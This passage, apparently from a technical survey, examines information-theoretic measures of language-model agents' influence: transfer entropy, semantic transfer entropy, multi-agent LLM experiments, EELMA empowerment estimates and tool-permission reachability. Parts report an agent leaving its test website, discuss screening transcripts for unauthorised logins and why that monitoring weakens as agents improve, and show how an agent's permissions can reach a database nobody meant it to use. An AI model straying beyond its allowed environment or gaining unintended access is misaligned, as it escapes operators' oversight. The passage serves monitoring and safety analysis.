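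Averaged over the whole row, transfer entropy to the next cell on the right was 0.08 bits per step, or 0.19 bits after conditioning on the other neighbour. The interventional measure gave 0.52 bits. Lizier and Prokopenko therefore recommend first finding the causes by intervention, then using transfer entropy to describe the computation the system performs.

### Two switches and one lamp

James and colleagues built two examples from the exclusive-or rule, whose output is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. One is equivalent to an agent that tosses a coin at every step and, on heads, presses a button that switches a service between on and off. Neither the record of presses nor the record of the service's states alone helps predict the next state, but together they determine it, so the transfer entropy from agent to service is 1 bit.

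James and colleagues consider this an overestimate of information flow, because the bit doesn't come from the agent alone. An analyst who started with the presses would attribute the bit to the service's past. This is a good objection to saying that a bit flowed from agent to service, but it matters less for influence, since such a button also gives an agent one bit of empowerment from a known starting state.

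The other example works like a staircase light with a switch at each end, where two people set the switches by independent coin tosses. The transfer entropy from either switch to the light is zero, even though the two switches together determine whether the light is on. Conditioning on the other switch raises each transfer entropy to 1 bit, so the two add up to 2 bits, although the light has only 1 bit of entropy.

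James and colleagues say both results surprise people who think of conditioning as subtraction. Conditioning on a variable removes the information it shares with the source, but adds information that only the two together provide. Conditioning on more possible common causes, as the news example seems to recommend, may therefore raise the transfer entropy.

### What the records of language-model agents lack

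The formula assumes that every process has a value at every step, but an agent may send five emails in a minute and then none for three days. *Transfer entropy in continuous time* (2016) notes that, for processes in general, there is no obvious way to estimate transfer entropy except by dividing time into bins. One-hour bins put all five emails in the same bin and lose their order. If the bins are one second long, the history needs more than 250,000 entries to cover three days, and nearly all of them are empty.

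The same paper derives a version for events at irregular times, in which only the events contribute to the average. Its main application is to neurons, whose spikes differ only in timing, whereas emails also differ in content and so have many more possible histories. If an analyst sorts the messages of two agents into ten kinds and sets k and l to 3, there are ten million combinations of past and next messages. An agent that sent 50 messages a day would need more than 500 years to send that many.

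Transfer entropy has a different problem with outcomes that vary continuously, such as prices and loading times. Bian and Bollt (2025), in *The problem of infinite information flow*, proved that when two processes together determine the next value exactly, transfer entropy is either zero or infinite under mild assumptions. When it is infinite, any finite estimate depends on how coarsely the analyst rounds the data. In their simplest example, halving the width of the rounding intervals adds exactly one bit to the estimate. Adding noise also gives a finite value, but for the maps they studied, that value depended only on the amount of noise.

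Language-model agents are also unusually likely to behave alike without contact. Copies of one model tend to react the same way to the same input, so a slow copy can appear to follow a fast one, as Y follows X in the news example. Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026), in *Who Convinced Whom?*, measured how much agreement arises this way. They gave three copies of a model the same question and let each reconsider its answer in repeated rounds without seeing the others'. Of the groups that disagreed at first, about 36% were unanimous by the twelfth round. When the copies could read each other's messages, 94% to 99% were.

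If two agents have both been told to write in French, the first agent's message makes the second agent's language easy to predict, whether or not the second agent reads it. Conditioning on the shared prompt would remove some of this kind of agreement from the estimate, but the analyst may not have the other agent's prompt. A missing prompt also affects any calculation that pools many conversations.

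### Behaviour that changes during the record

Transfer entropy is usually estimated by assuming that probabilities stay constant throughout the record. *Non-Stationarity Breaks Permutation Surrogates in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Papadopoulos and Psannis, 2026) tested what happens when they change. The agents were simple reinforcement learners, not language models, and played two games for 12,000 rounds. Each learner began by choosing at random and explored less and less until about round 7,800.

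Papadopoulos and Psannis then paired learners from separate runs, which could not have affected each other, and applied a standard permutation test. They shuffled the source's actions 200 times and counted a link if fewer than ten of the shuffled records gave a transfer entropy as high as the real one. This test should find a false link in about 5% of such pairs, but it found one in all 2,000 pairs in one game and in 99.95% of pairs in the other.

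The cause was the shared trend. A random-looking action by one learner suggests an early round, when the other learner also acts at random. Shuffling the source across the whole record destroys that clue, so the real record always seems more informative than the shuffled ones. The table shows how often each procedure reported a link between unconnected learners.

| Procedure | Social dilemma | Coordination game |
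|---|---|---|
| Shuffle the source across the whole record | 100% | 99.95% |
| Shift the source in time instead of shuffling it | 100% | 98.2% |
| Discard the first 8,000 rounds, then shuffle | 3.05% | 11.8% |
| Condition on the stage of training | 5.05% | 8.55% |
| Shuffle only within blocks of training time | 5.25% | 5.50% |

Shuffling within blocks was the only remedy that worked in both games. When Papadopoulos and Psannis added artificial links of a certain strength to the social dilemma, it also detected more of them than conditioning did (82.5% against 58.0%). But it was not reliable when the social dilemma had four learners instead of one, where its error rate rose to 9.80%. It can also miss influence that builds up slowly, because a slow change looks like a trend.

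In the social dilemma, ignoring values below a threshold high enough to remove every false link would also have removed 21.7% of the real ones.

The researchers produced the same failure with artificial coin tosses whose bias drifted, so the failure doesn't depend on learning. A deployed language-model agent may drift because its notes accumulate, its user changes the instructions or its provider replaces the model. Two unconnected agents that are both busier on weekdays also share a trend. Shuffling within blocks could help, but the blocks in this study contained roughly 50 to 750 rounds, and many agents will not send that many messages before something changes again.

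### Semantic transfer entropy

In *Information Dynamics of Language Communication*, Goodall, Luppi and Mediano (2026) take the probabilities from a language model, so they don't need to count repeated messages. Their measure, semantic transfer entropy, estimates how much one speaker's messages help predict the words of another speaker's next message.

They first give the estimating model, Llama 3.2-3B, the whole conversation and note the probability it assigns to each token of the target speaker's next message. They then repeat the calculation with an attention mask. Attention is the mechanism by which the model draws on earlier tokens, and the mask stops the tokens of the target's message from drawing on the source's recent messages. For a message of L tokens, the estimate is

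$$\widehat{T}_{X\to Y} = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{i=1}^{L}\Big[\log_2 p(y_i \mid \text{full conversation}) - \log_2 p(y_i \mid X\text{'s messages masked})\Big],$$

which Goodall and colleagues average over all the target's messages.

Masking the source's messages leaves the text in place and cuts only the direct route. Deleting them would be simpler, but it would also change how the model processes every later message. Masking still leaves an indirect route, because the model processes the messages in between with access to the source.

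Goodall and colleagues applied the measure to 300 conversations in which one person tried to persuade another to donate to charity. The average was 1.70 bits per token from persuader to persuadee and 0.05 bits in the opposite direction, and 98% of the conversations showed this imbalance. At 1.70 bits, conditioning on the persuader's messages multiplied the probability of a typical token in the persuadee's reply by about 3.2. In the other direction, the probability rose by about 3.5%.

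Several persuasion strategies were associated with lower values, with the largest difference for personal stories, at about half a standard deviation (−0.51). The differences were smaller for appeals to credibility (−0.45), making a small request before a larger one (−0.40) and explaining how donations work (−0.39). Goodall and colleagues suggest that such messages are self-contained and so do little to determine the wording of the reply. They stress that this doesn't make the strategies ineffective. A story could lead someone to donate and still get only "I see" in reply. They could not check this well because the donation data were unsuitable for correlating with the measure.

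Higher transfer entropy is not necessarily better for the person being influenced. In recorded therapy sessions, transfer entropy from therapist to client averaged 1.62 bits per token in the 23 sessions that experts rated as low quality and 0.76 in the 110 they rated as high quality. Goodall and colleagues think the weaker therapists were steering the conversation while the better ones followed the client.

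The main results held with two other estimating models, which is good evidence that one speaker's words help to predict the other's. Goodall and colleagues list three conditions that a causal reading must also meet: the conversation's statistics must stay the same throughout, no hidden factor may influence both speakers, and the estimating model must predict accurately. Real conversations often break the first two, since topics change and speakers share a background. Some of the influence in the charity conversations is surely real, because people answer the questions they are asked, but we can't tell from the 1.70 bits how much of the reply the persuadee would have written anyway.

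Masking the persuader's messages changes what the estimating model can use but has no effect on the person who wrote the reply. If the target is itself a language model and the analyst uses that same model as the estimator, the method becomes an experiment. The mask then changes what the target can read, and the two probabilities describe what it would write with and without the persuader's messages.

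Batra and colleagues ran experiments of this kind, comparing two interventions: blocking attention to other agents' messages with a mask, and replacing those messages with neutral filler. In Qwen3.5-9B, blocking removed only 80% as much of the effect as replacement did, because most of that model's layers carry context forward without the kind of attention a mask can block. In Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-4-E4B, blocking removed 132% and 117% as much, so the mask must have disturbed something besides the message. Replacing the message therefore seems the safer test when an analyst can rerun the agent.

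### Experiments on groups of language models

Researchers who run their own groups of agents can restart them and change one thing at a time. Besides the work of Batra and colleagues, *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Riedl, 2025) and *Who Is the Influencer?* (Minegishi, Feng and colleagues, 2026) illustrate how much the conclusions depend on what the researchers change.

| Study | Agents in each group | What each agent learns about the others | What the researchers varied |
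|---|---|---|---|
| Riedl | 10 copies of GPT-4.1 in the main experiments | Only whether the group's total was too high or too low | The prompt, with 200 groups for each of three versions |
| Batra and colleagues | 3 copies of one model | The others' full answers and reasoning | Whether agents see these messages, and what the messages contain |
| Minegishi and colleagues | 24 agents of different sizes from one model family | One label at a time, from a random partner | Which model starts with which label |

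Riedl's agents had to choose numbers that added up to a hidden target. One prompt gave only the rules, a second added a persona for each agent, and a third also included an instruction to think about what the other agents might do. Riedl measured how much information the current guesses of three agents together gave about the group's next error. After Riedl corrected for time trends and small samples, this information was clearly above zero only with the third prompt.

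Because Riedl assigned the prompts, the experiment shows that the prompt changed how the agents coordinated, but not which agent influenced which. All ten agents received the same feedback, which acts as a common cause like the news bit, although each guess also slightly affects the next feedback. Riedl claims no causal direction beyond the order of events. The evidence for synergy, meaning information that agents provide only jointly, comes mostly from pooling the groups. On one main test, only about 3.5% of individual groups passed the usual significance threshold, while the pooled result was highly significant. Success rates did not differ significantly between the prompts.

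Batra and colleagues could identify influence more directly because they controlled the messages. With Qwen3.5-9B, showing an agent only the reasoning of peers who disagreed with it multiplied the odds of it giving their answer rather than its own by about 3.7. Showing only their final answers multiplied those odds by about 1.8. Peers' influence was often present before the agent began reasoning. When an agent changed its answer after reading its peers' messages, forcing it to answer before it had written any reasoning produced the new answer 65.4% of the time, compared with 22.3% for agents that changed their answers without seeing any peers.

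Debate improved accuracy over a simple vote by at most about one percentage point. But compared with agents that reconsidered alone, it raised the share of questions on which all three agents agreed on a wrong answer by 3.1 to 7.4 points. A measure of influence would count both the shared errors and the corrections as influence.

Minegishi and colleagues used meaningless five-letter labels, so no label was correct. In their main experiments, they ran eight agents on each of three models, one large, one medium and one small, and filled each agent's memory with its model's label. At each step, a random speaker said a label and a random listener remembered it, until the group agreed. They ran 108 trials for each of seven model families and rotated the labels between models. The strongest model's label won most often in every family. For Gemma 4, it won 78% of trials, compared with the 33% expected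 by chance. When they mixed three models of similar size from different families, the labels won 39%, 36% and 25% of trials, with no clear leader.

Because the researchers set the starting labels, these results are interventional and can be expressed in bits. If the action is the label given to the eight copies of the largest Gemma model, and the outcome is the label the group adopts, a 78% win rate corresponds to about 0.6 bits out of a possible 1.58. This value depends on the opposing models, and if they were equally strong, the win rate would fall to a third and the information to zero.

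Minegishi and colleagues suspect that larger models win because they stick more consistently to the most common label in their memory. They estimate that when 60% of an agent's memory is one of two labels, the largest Gemma model outputs that label 77% of the time and the smallest 72%. The extreme case is an agent scripted to output the same label regardless of its input. They cite earlier work in which a minority of such agents overturned a group's convention. The transfer entropy from each of those agents to the rest of the group is zero, because its label never varies.

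## Estimating empowerment from agent transcripts

Researchers can also estimate an agent's effective empowerment directly from records of its behaviour. *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (Jinyeop Song, Jeff Gore and Max Kleiman-Weiner, first posted in 2025 and published at ICML in 2026) presents EELMA, a method that estimates empowerment in bits from an agent's transcripts. The paper reports values for agents in two text games, on four test websites and at two simulated customer-service desks. These results are the best practical reply so far to the claim that nobody can measure empowerment for such agents.

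The motive for estimating empowerment from transcripts was that people have to design benchmark tasks, and the results show only whether an agent completed them. A measure that doesn't require specified goals might also detect an agent gaining influence that no task was designed to test.

### From a transcript to a number of bits

EELMA starts from triples of a state, the action the agent took there, and a later state from the same run. A state is the text the agent was reading, such as the contents of a web page. An embedding model converts each text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. A small trainable network then compresses each list to 32 numbers.

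Further networks then learn to match moments with their futures through contrastive estimation. Each round of training uses 256 triples. For each triple, the networks score the later state that followed and 255 others that followed different moments, and training raises the score of the real one relative to the rest. To do well, the networks have to give high scores to later states that are much more likely after this moment than in general.

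EELMA trains two such scores. One uses only the current state s, and the other uses both the state and the action a. If training succeeds, they approach

$$g(s,s_*) = \log_2\frac{P(s_*\mid s)}{P(s_*)}, \qquad f(s,a,s_*) = \log_2\frac{P(s_*\mid s,a)}{P(s_*)},$$

where s∗ is the later state. Subtracting g from f cancels P(s∗), and averaging the difference over the records gives the mutual information between action and later state for an agent whose current state is known:

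$$I(A;S_*\mid S) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(S,A,S_*) - g(S,S_*)\big].$$

Suppose an agent is on a page with two links and follows each half the time. The page behind the left link makes up 1% of all later states in the records. When the agent clicks that link, the score without the action should be log₂(0.5/0.01), or 5.6 bits, and the score with the action should be log₂(1/0.01), or 6.6 bits. The difference is 1 bit, which is correct for a free choice between two pages.

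Each score also contains an offset that training doesn't determine, because adding the same amount to the scores of all 256 candidates doesn't change their order. Song and colleagues treat the offsets as constants that cancel in the subtraction, apart from a residual bias.

Collecting the transcripts takes most of the resources. On the test websites, training EELMA added about 5% to the resources used for collection, and the estimates stabilized after about half of the data.

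### What the estimate refers to

EELMA estimates effective empowerment, so its result depends on how much the agent's actions vary. In EELMA's records, that variation comes largely from the tasks. In the game Gridworld, for example, an agent moves around a small grid towards a goal that the experimenters choose at random, and it makes different moves from the same cell when the goals differ. For the websites, Song and colleagues used a language model to write additional tasks to get enough runs. A different list of tasks could give the same agent a different score.

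EELMA's estimate also depends on a learned grouping of pages. The embedding model and the networks trained on top of it in effect determine which pages count as the same. In one test, Song and colleagues compared three embedding models on a version of Gridworld where they could calculate the exact values. The typical error ranged from 0.034 to 0.054 bits, and the smallest model had the lowest error. Leaving the embedding model unchanged gave an error of 0.107 bits, adjusting it lightly gave 0.056, and retraining all of it made the training collapse. These errors are small, but the researchers could find the best setting only because they had exact values for comparison. They had none for the websites, where they switched to a much larger embedding model that could handle long pages.

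An agent's goal can also make an action look influential when it isn't. Suppose experimenters pick tea or coffee at random and tell an agent to buy it. The agent first searches for reviews of the product and then puts it in the basket. The search predicts the contents of the basket perfectly, so EELMA should assign it 1 bit. But if someone replaced the search for tea reviews with one for coffee reviews, the agent would still buy tea, because it was told to.

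That bit reflects the whole agent's control over what ends up in the basket, because the experimenters assigned the product at random. Attributing it to the search is a mistake. The same problem can arise in Gridworld, where the agent's instructions contain the goal but its observations don't. An analyst with a sandbox could check for this by substituting a different action, although that would require extra runs.

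### Checks against direct counting

In the games, the researchers could compare EELMA with direct counting, which estimates the probability of each later state from how often it followed each action. Gridworld had a five-by-five grid with boxes. Immovable boxes enclosed the agent in one version and left a route open in another, and in a third the agent could move the boxes. The Tower of Hanoi puzzle had four disks and three rods, which allow 81 arrangements. The agents ran on GPT-4o-mini in Gridworld and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the Tower of Hanoi, and produced 800 transcripts in total.

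EELMA's estimates ranked the situations sensibly. Empowerment was lowest for the enclosed agent, higher with an open route and highest with movable boxes. In the Tower of Hanoi, it was higher when the disks were spread over several rods than when they were all on one. Legal moves scored higher than illegal ones, which leave the state unchanged. For a single state, the estimates typically differed from direct counting by 0.056 bits in Gridworld and 0.158 bits in the Tower of Hanoi.

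Song and colleagues then had a small language model reword every observation, so that "agent location: (2, 3)" might become a sentence about an agent sitting comfortably at that position. Direct counting now had a typical error of 0.302 bits in Gridworld, compared with 0.048 for EELMA. Counting fails because almost every description is new, so the records contain only one action for each, and an action that never varies carries no information. The embedding model gives similar numbers to different descriptions of one position, so EELMA can still pool them.

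The table shows the average estimates in bits.

| Method | Gridworld | Tower of Hanoi |
|---|---|---|
| Direct counting, fixed wording | 0.134 | 0.295 |
| EELMA, fixed wording | 0.149 | 0.223 |
| Direct counting, reworded | 0.011 | 0.082 |
| EELMA, reworded | 0.155 | 0.025 |

Rewording made almost no difference to EELMA's average in Gridworld but reduced it almost to zero in the Tower of Hanoi. Song and colleagues acknowledge this decline and suggest that the puzzle needs more careful rewording or a better-adapted embedding model. Some of the reworded sentences were poor, including one that described a stack of four disks as "quadruple", "third", "pair" and "first".

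The paper nevertheless gives EELMA's root-mean-square error on the reworded puzzle as 0.127 bits, which is lower than its error with fixed wording. This is hard to reconcile with an average estimate that is 0.27 bits too low, because the root-mean-square error over a set of states can't be smaller than the error in their average. The two figures must weight the states differently or come from different runs. The evidence that EELMA handles paraphrase is therefore good for Gridworld but doubtful for the Tower of Hanoi.

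The researchers gave Gemini 2.5 Flash a definition of empowerment and a summary of the transcripts, and asked it to rate each state from 0 to 10. They report that its ratings were 10 to 25 times too high, but the true values were fractions of a bit, so much of the gap could come from the difference in scale.

In the games, the estimates also depend strongly on the agent's skill. When Song and colleagues removed the instruction to reason step by step before acting, estimated empowerment fell from 0.19 to 0.01 bits in Gridworld and from 0.29 to 0.09 bits in the Tower of Hanoi. Potential empowerment did not change, because the available moves and their effects stayed the same. This sensitivity is useful for comparing the competence of two agents, but the lower figures could badly mislead someone who wants to know what an agent's tools would allow an attacker to do.

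### Four test websites

WebArena is a benchmark of realistic tasks on private copies of websites. Song and colleagues tested GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4o, o3 and Qwen2.5-32B on four of its sites: GitLab, Reddit, an online shop and the shop's administration pages. These models date from 2024 or 2025, and today's agents are far more capable.

The paper mainly tests whether empowerment tracks discounted reward, which gives credit for completing a task and more credit for completing it in fewer steps. The proof connecting the two assumes that every state stays reachable, so the case for using empowerment to measure capability depends mainly on empirical comparisons like this one. The paper reports correlations of 0.83 to 0.94 on GitLab, Reddit and the administration pages, and no relationship in the shop.

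These correlations come from very few models. The paper's averages for the three OpenAI models give correlations of 0.94 on GitLab, 0.86 on Reddit and 0.83 on the administration pages, so the reported range seems to use only these three models, and not Qwen. With three data points, two unrelated, normally distributed quantities would show a correlation of at least 0.94, positive or negative, about 23% of the time, and of at least 0.83 about 37% of the time. On all three sites the correlation is high mainly because GPT-4o came first on both measures.

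Across all 16 combinations of model and site, the rank correlation was 0.39. Even with 16 independent points, it would have to reach about 0.5 to pass the usual test of significance, and these points aren't independent because each model appears four times. EELMA still did better than simpler measures computed from the same transcripts. The best of those, how evenly an agent spreads its visits over different states, had a correlation of 0.16, and the share of unique states had one of −0.38.

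The table shows how many tasks each OpenAI model completed on each site, followed by its estimated empowerment.

| Site | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitLab | 11.1%, 0.42 bits | 14.4%, 0.51 bits | 12.2%, 0.38 bits |
| Reddit | 4.7%, 0.42 bits | 14.2%, 0.71 bits | 17.1%, 0.39 bits |
| Shop | 15.5%, 0.50 bits | 12.8%, 0.69 bits | 15.0%, 0.55 bits |
| Shop administration | 9.3%, 0.36 bits | 14.8%, 0.46 bits | 17.0%, 0.36 bits |

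On Reddit, o3 completed more tasks than GPT-4o but had only about half its empowerment. Over all four sites, o3 completed 99 tasks, GPT-4o 92 and GPT-4o-mini 71, yet o3 and GPT-4o-mini had the same average empowerment, 0.42 bits. Song and colleagues attribute the difference in discounted reward to speed, since successful runs on Reddit took o3 about 20 steps on average and GPT-4o about 14. Speed may also account for part of the difference in empowerment. EELMA compares each action with a state a limited number of steps later, so an agent that works slowly may have changed little by then. If so, empowerment and discounted reward agree partly because both tend to be higher for faster agents. A user who cares about getting the job done, and not about the number of steps, would prefer o3.

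The shop tasks show another limit. They include questions such as the price range of a certain printer, and Song and colleagues suggest that the bottleneck was reasoning about numbers. An agent that reads the right pages but works out the wrong range has influenced its browser as much as one that gets the range right. The answer comes at the end of the run, so no later page depends on it.

The estimates also vary with random choices made when training EELMA. Three training runs on the same kind of transcripts estimated GPT-4o-mini's empowerment on Reddit at 0.37, 0.43 and 0.47 bits. Its lead over o3 on Reddit, 0.42 against 0.39, is therefore too small to be meaningful, but the gap between o3 and GPT-4o is much larger than this variation.

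### High scores without useful control

Qwen performed poorly on the Reddit tasks, but its estimated empowerment was about the same as that of GPT-4o-mini and o3. It left the test site at more than twice the rate of any other model. In the 43 runs where it left, about 57% of its outside visits were to the real Reddit, 21% to blank pages and 18% to Reddit's help pages. Each kind of page gave the agent something different to read, and Song and colleagues conclude that this variety inflated the score.

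Whether the score was wrong depends on its use. Qwen did control which page its browser displayed, and an operator would want to know that an agent had left its test environment. But EELMA counts visiting a page the same as posting on it, because both change the text the agent reads next. Anyone using the score to rank models by capability would have placed Qwen level with models that did much better. Using it to look for dangerous influence would have turned up Qwen too, although it was mostly reading the wrong website.

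Tool calls produced a similar problem in τ-bench, which simulates customer service for an airline and a retailer. Song and colleagues tested Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters. On the airline tasks, of which the models completed 28% to 34%, empowerment rose with model size from 0.59 to 0.71 to 0.74 bits. This ranked the models in the same order as discounted reward, but a random ranking of three models would do so one time in six.

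The order reversed for the retailer, where the models completed only 3% to 7% of tasks. The smaller models invented many different invalid tool calls, and each produced a different error message. Because the errors depended on the calls, the score was high even though the calls achieved nothing, as with an echo command.

Song and colleagues describe this as a boundary condition, with empowerment becoming less informative when all the models perform near the floor. This fairly describes the retail results. But finding out whether models are near the floor requires setting tasks and scoring them, and the measure was attractive because it would make this unnecessary. Agents using unfamiliar tools that have no benchmark yet are also the most likely to make varied invalid calls.

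### Detecting a login

The most promising result for safety comes from a change to the shop's administration site, where agents normally start logged in. Song and colleagues removed the automatic login, so an agent had to find a page with the username and password and type them in. GPT-4o with a memory of one earlier step did this in 137 of 182 runs. GPT-4o-mini never did, and GPT-4o without memory failed in all 20 of its runs.

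EELMA can score single actions as well as whole agents. Averaged by run, typing valid login details scored 0.268 bits and typing invalid ones scored −0.094 bits. The difference was clear for passwords (0.154 against −0.112) but not statistically significant for usernames, which had only 22 invalid entries. EELMA was given no information that logging in mattered, and the benchmark did not reward it. The researchers propose using such scores to screen transcripts for moments when an agent gains access it shouldn't have.

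The negative values are errors, because the average information an action carries about the future can't be less than zero, either for an agent as a whole or for one action in a given state. Song and colleagues attribute them to small samples and approximation. An average error of at least 0.09 bits doesn't account for a difference of 0.36 bits, but it is large compared with many of the differences between models on the websites.

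A more serious limit for monitoring is that an agent's successful logins would stand out less as it got better at breaking into an account. The score measures how much an action changes the forecast, and that depends on how often the agent takes the action. The transcripts contained 244 valid password entries and 265 invalid ones. If a valid entry always leads to the administration pages and an invalid one never does, a valid entry is worth log₂(509/244), or about 1.06 bits. For an agent that enters the right password 99% of the time, the same login is worth only log₂(1/0.99), or about 0.01 bits, because success is already nearly certain given the current page.

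Training EELMA on transcripts from many different agents could help, since weaker agents would supply the failed attempts. But it can still learn what follows a login only from transcripts that include logins, and it has no basis for recognising a kind of access that no agent in the transcripts has gained.

### How much a sample can certify

EELMA's averages for whole agents are all below one bit. Potential empowerment can be far larger, up to about 16,600 bits for a 1,000-token message. There is a mathematical limit on estimating such large values from samples.

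McAllester and Stratos (2020), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, consider methods that take N independent samples of two variables and return a lower bound on their mutual information. They require the bound to be right at least 99% of the time whatever the distribution, so the method can't rely on special assumptions. They prove that, for N of at least 50, any such method will, at least 96% of the time, return a bound B with

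$$B \le 2\ln N + 5 \ \text{nats}.$$

A nat is the unit of information based on natural logarithms, and equals about 1.44 bits. With 10,000 samples, the limit is 23.4 nats, or about 34 bits. Doubling the number of samples raises the limit by only 2 bits, so the number of samples needed to certify 16,600 bits would have about 2,500 digits.

Suppose an agent saves 10,000 different messages to files. If it is choosing from all possible 1,000-token messages, each file carries 16,600 bits about its action. If it is choosing from a fixed list of ten billion messages, each file carries just 33 bits, but the chance of a repeat in 10,000 attempts is still only about 0.5%. The two agents' records look alike, so a method that must not overstate the second agent's information can't report more than about 33 bits for the first.

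The theorem applies when the analyst doesn't know how the agent chooses its actions, as with transcripts. An experimenter who writes the messages herself can avoid it. If she saves 10,000 random messages of 1,000 tokens and every one comes back unchanged, she can be 99% confident that fewer than one in 2,000 would fail. Fano's inequality, which limits how much uncertainty can remain when guesses are nearly always right, then implies the capacity is at least 99.9% of the 16,600 bits in each message.

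This works because every message has an effect and she knows how to recover each message from the outcome. Random text typed into a website usually does nothing, and 10,000 random attempts won't find a password. To certify that potential empowerment is large, we therefore need to know how the software works or have a good idea of which actions to try, and ordinary transcripts may not contain either kind of information.

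The theorem matters much less for values below one bit, since the limit is about 18 bits even with 50 samples. Contrastive estimation has a tighter limit, because picking the right future from 256 candidates every time demonstrates at most log₂ 256, or 8 bits, for each of EELMA's two scores. This could cause trouble if the current page already identified the run so precisely that the network made no mistakes without the action, since including the action could not then raise the score.

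EELMA doesn't provide a certified bound. Contrastive estimation gives a lower bound for each kind of score, but the difference between two lower bounds can be too high or too low. If training leaves the score without the action 0.3 bits too low and the score with it 0.1 bits too low, the estimate is 0.2 bits too high.

McAllester and Stratos also propose an estimator that can reach large values because it lacks the guarantee. It fits one model to predict a variable without the second variable and another to predict it from the second variable, then subtracts the second model's prediction error from the first's. In a simulation with a true value of 106.3 nats, their estimator gave about 104.2, while a contrastive estimator with 128 candidates stopped at 4.85, the natural logarithm of 128. Their estimate was 120 bits for pairs of related news articles and −2.4 bits for randomly matched articles,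 close to the correct value of zero.

Language models predict text well, so the same approach could suit agents. One model would predict the next page from the current page, another would also use the agent's action, and the estimate would be the difference between their prediction errors. Semantic transfer entropy relies on a similar subtraction. But either model could predict worse than the analyst thinks, so nobody would know whether the estimate was too high or too low.

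### Estimating the maximum

True effective empowerment is only a lower bound on potential empowerment. Garg, Myers and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Empowerment from Offline Data for Intrinsically Motivated Exploration*, warn that this bound can be very weak. They call EELMA the closest earlier work to their own. They try to estimate the maximum from existing records, without running the agent again.

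Their method trains a new policy that isn't in the records. The policy has 50 skills, each trained to lead to different later states, and the method predicts those states by joining pieces of different runs. If one run goes from A to B and another goes from B to C, the method can infer that an agent could go from A to C, even though no run did. The estimate is the amount of information the later state gives about which skill was chosen, so it can't exceed log₂ 50, or about 5.6 bits.

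Garg and colleagues tested this in simulations of a four-legged robot in a maze, the same robot with a ball, a point moving between teleporters, and a robot arm with a block. The estimates were high at the maze's junctions and near the ball, and low at teleporter entrances, where the agent can't control where it will emerge. Computing the maximum exactly is intractable in such environments, so they judged the estimates by whether the pattern made sense. EELMA's approach, adapted to the same data, captured only the coarser trends.

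Joining runs in this way assumes that what happens after B doesn't depend on how the agent got there. A complete description of a simulated robot meets that condition, but a web page often doesn't. Two agents can see the same login form when one has a single attempt left before the site locks the account and the other has five. The method would join their runs as if they were in the same state. It also keeps its invented policy close to the recorded actions, which would exclude many of the rare messages that make a language-model agent's potential empowerment so large.

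The alternative is to let the agent learn skills through interaction. In *Scaling Empowered Agents*, Ji, Lin and colleagues (2026) train skills this way and use the skills' effective empowerment from each starting state as an estimate of the maximum. A second policy seeks out states where the estimate is high. In Crafter, a game about gathering resources and surviving, agents trained with this method learned to make tools and to build shelters at night, when enemies appear.

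The researchers had to choose the outcome variable carefully because, they warn, an agent may otherwise score highly by disturbing meaningless variables that it can control. In Crafter they counted only the agent's inventory, because an agent rewarded for control over its health might learn to injure itself.

### A programmer's empowerment

Language models can also supply the probabilities directly, without contrastive training. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025) uses this approach to estimate a human programmer's empowerment, so that a coding assistant can leave important decisions to the programmer.

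The action is the next token the programmer writes, and the outcome is the later text of the program. The mutual information between them can't exceed the entropy of the next token, which is high when the programmer could plausibly write many things. Ellis and colleagues estimate this entropy from a single sample, by taking the negative logarithm of the probability that a language model assigns to what the programmer wrote. Routine code has a high probability, so it gives the programmer little empowerment.

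The assistant learns to complete the routine parts and then stop. For each point in a program in the training data, the method finds the longest continuation whose total surprise stays below a threshold, and trains the assistant to suggest it. The simulations used a threshold of 0.32 bits, which means the language model must assign the whole continuation a probability above 80%. A study with 18 people used a looser threshold of 4 bits, and 78% of them preferred this assistant to an untrained one capped at 20 tokens per suggestion. They accepted 8.1% of its suggestions and 6.2% of the other's, and deleted less of what they had accepted from it.

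The study is good evidence that unpredictability is a useful signal for when an assistant should stop, but weaker evidence that the method measures influence. If the outcome is the text of the program, and the programmer's token stays in it, the text determines the token, so the token's entropy equals its mutual information with the text. An unusual variable name then counts as much as an equally unexpected choice of algorithm. If the outcome is instead what the program does when run, the name usually has no effect, and the entropy could be far higher than the programmer's real influence.

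## Counting what an agent's tool calls can reach

EELMA needs transcripts, so it can't help a user decide whether to connect another account that the agent hasn't used yet. The user could instead work out what the agent's tools would let it reach. This requires only a list of the tools and permissions, not predictions of how websites or people will respond. Analysts use the result as a surrogate for empowerment because they can compute it for a deployed agent.

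### The reachable set

The calculation uses a directed graph whose nodes are tools, data and permissions. One-way links, called edges, run from each node to the nodes it enables. For example, a permission enables a tool, the tool produces data, and another tool may need that data. The reachable set contains everything the agent can obtain or change from its starting permissions.

Let S₀ be those permissions and any data the agent already has. Each tool t has requirements Q(t) and results P(t), which include both the data it returns and the things it changes. In each round, the analyst finds every tool whose requirements are all in the set and adds its results:

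$$S_{k+1} = S_k \cup \bigcup_{t:\,Q(t)\subseteq S_k} P(t).$$

The calculation ends when a round adds nothing new.

Security researchers use similar quantities, often called "blast radius". *SoK* (2025), a survey of trust and authorisation in agent systems, describes one version as the set of all resources an agent can access in a permission graph. In *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026), an edge means permission to "access or influence", such as the edge from a user to their own calendar. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) includes whatever one mistake can reach before the next authorisation decision. This definition also provides a horizon, because the count stops where the agent next needs approval rather than after a fixed number of steps.

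### Mail, files and a database

Suppose a shop's agent has six tools: search mail, send mail, read files, write files, query the customer database and update the customer database. It starts with permission to use the mail and file tools but not the database tools. However, one of the files contains the database login. To send mail, the agent also needs an address, which it can find in old messages or in the customer records.

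In the first round, the agent can search mail, read files and write files, which gives it addresses and the database login. In the second round, it can send mail and both query and update the database. The third round adds nothing. The table shows what happens when the shop removes one permission.

| Starting permissions | Tools the agent can use | What the agent can change |
|---|---|---|
| All four | 6 | Files, database, other people's inboxes |
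| All except reading mail | 5 | Files, database, other people's inboxes |
| All except sending mail | 5 | Files, database |
| All except reading files | 3 | Files, other people's inboxes |
| All except writing files | 5 | Database, other people's inboxes |

Removing the permission to read files halves the number of usable tools and cuts the agent off from a database that nobody meant it to use. Without the permission to read mail, the agent loses only the search tool, because it can still find addresses in the customer records. Neither result is obvious from the list of permissions.

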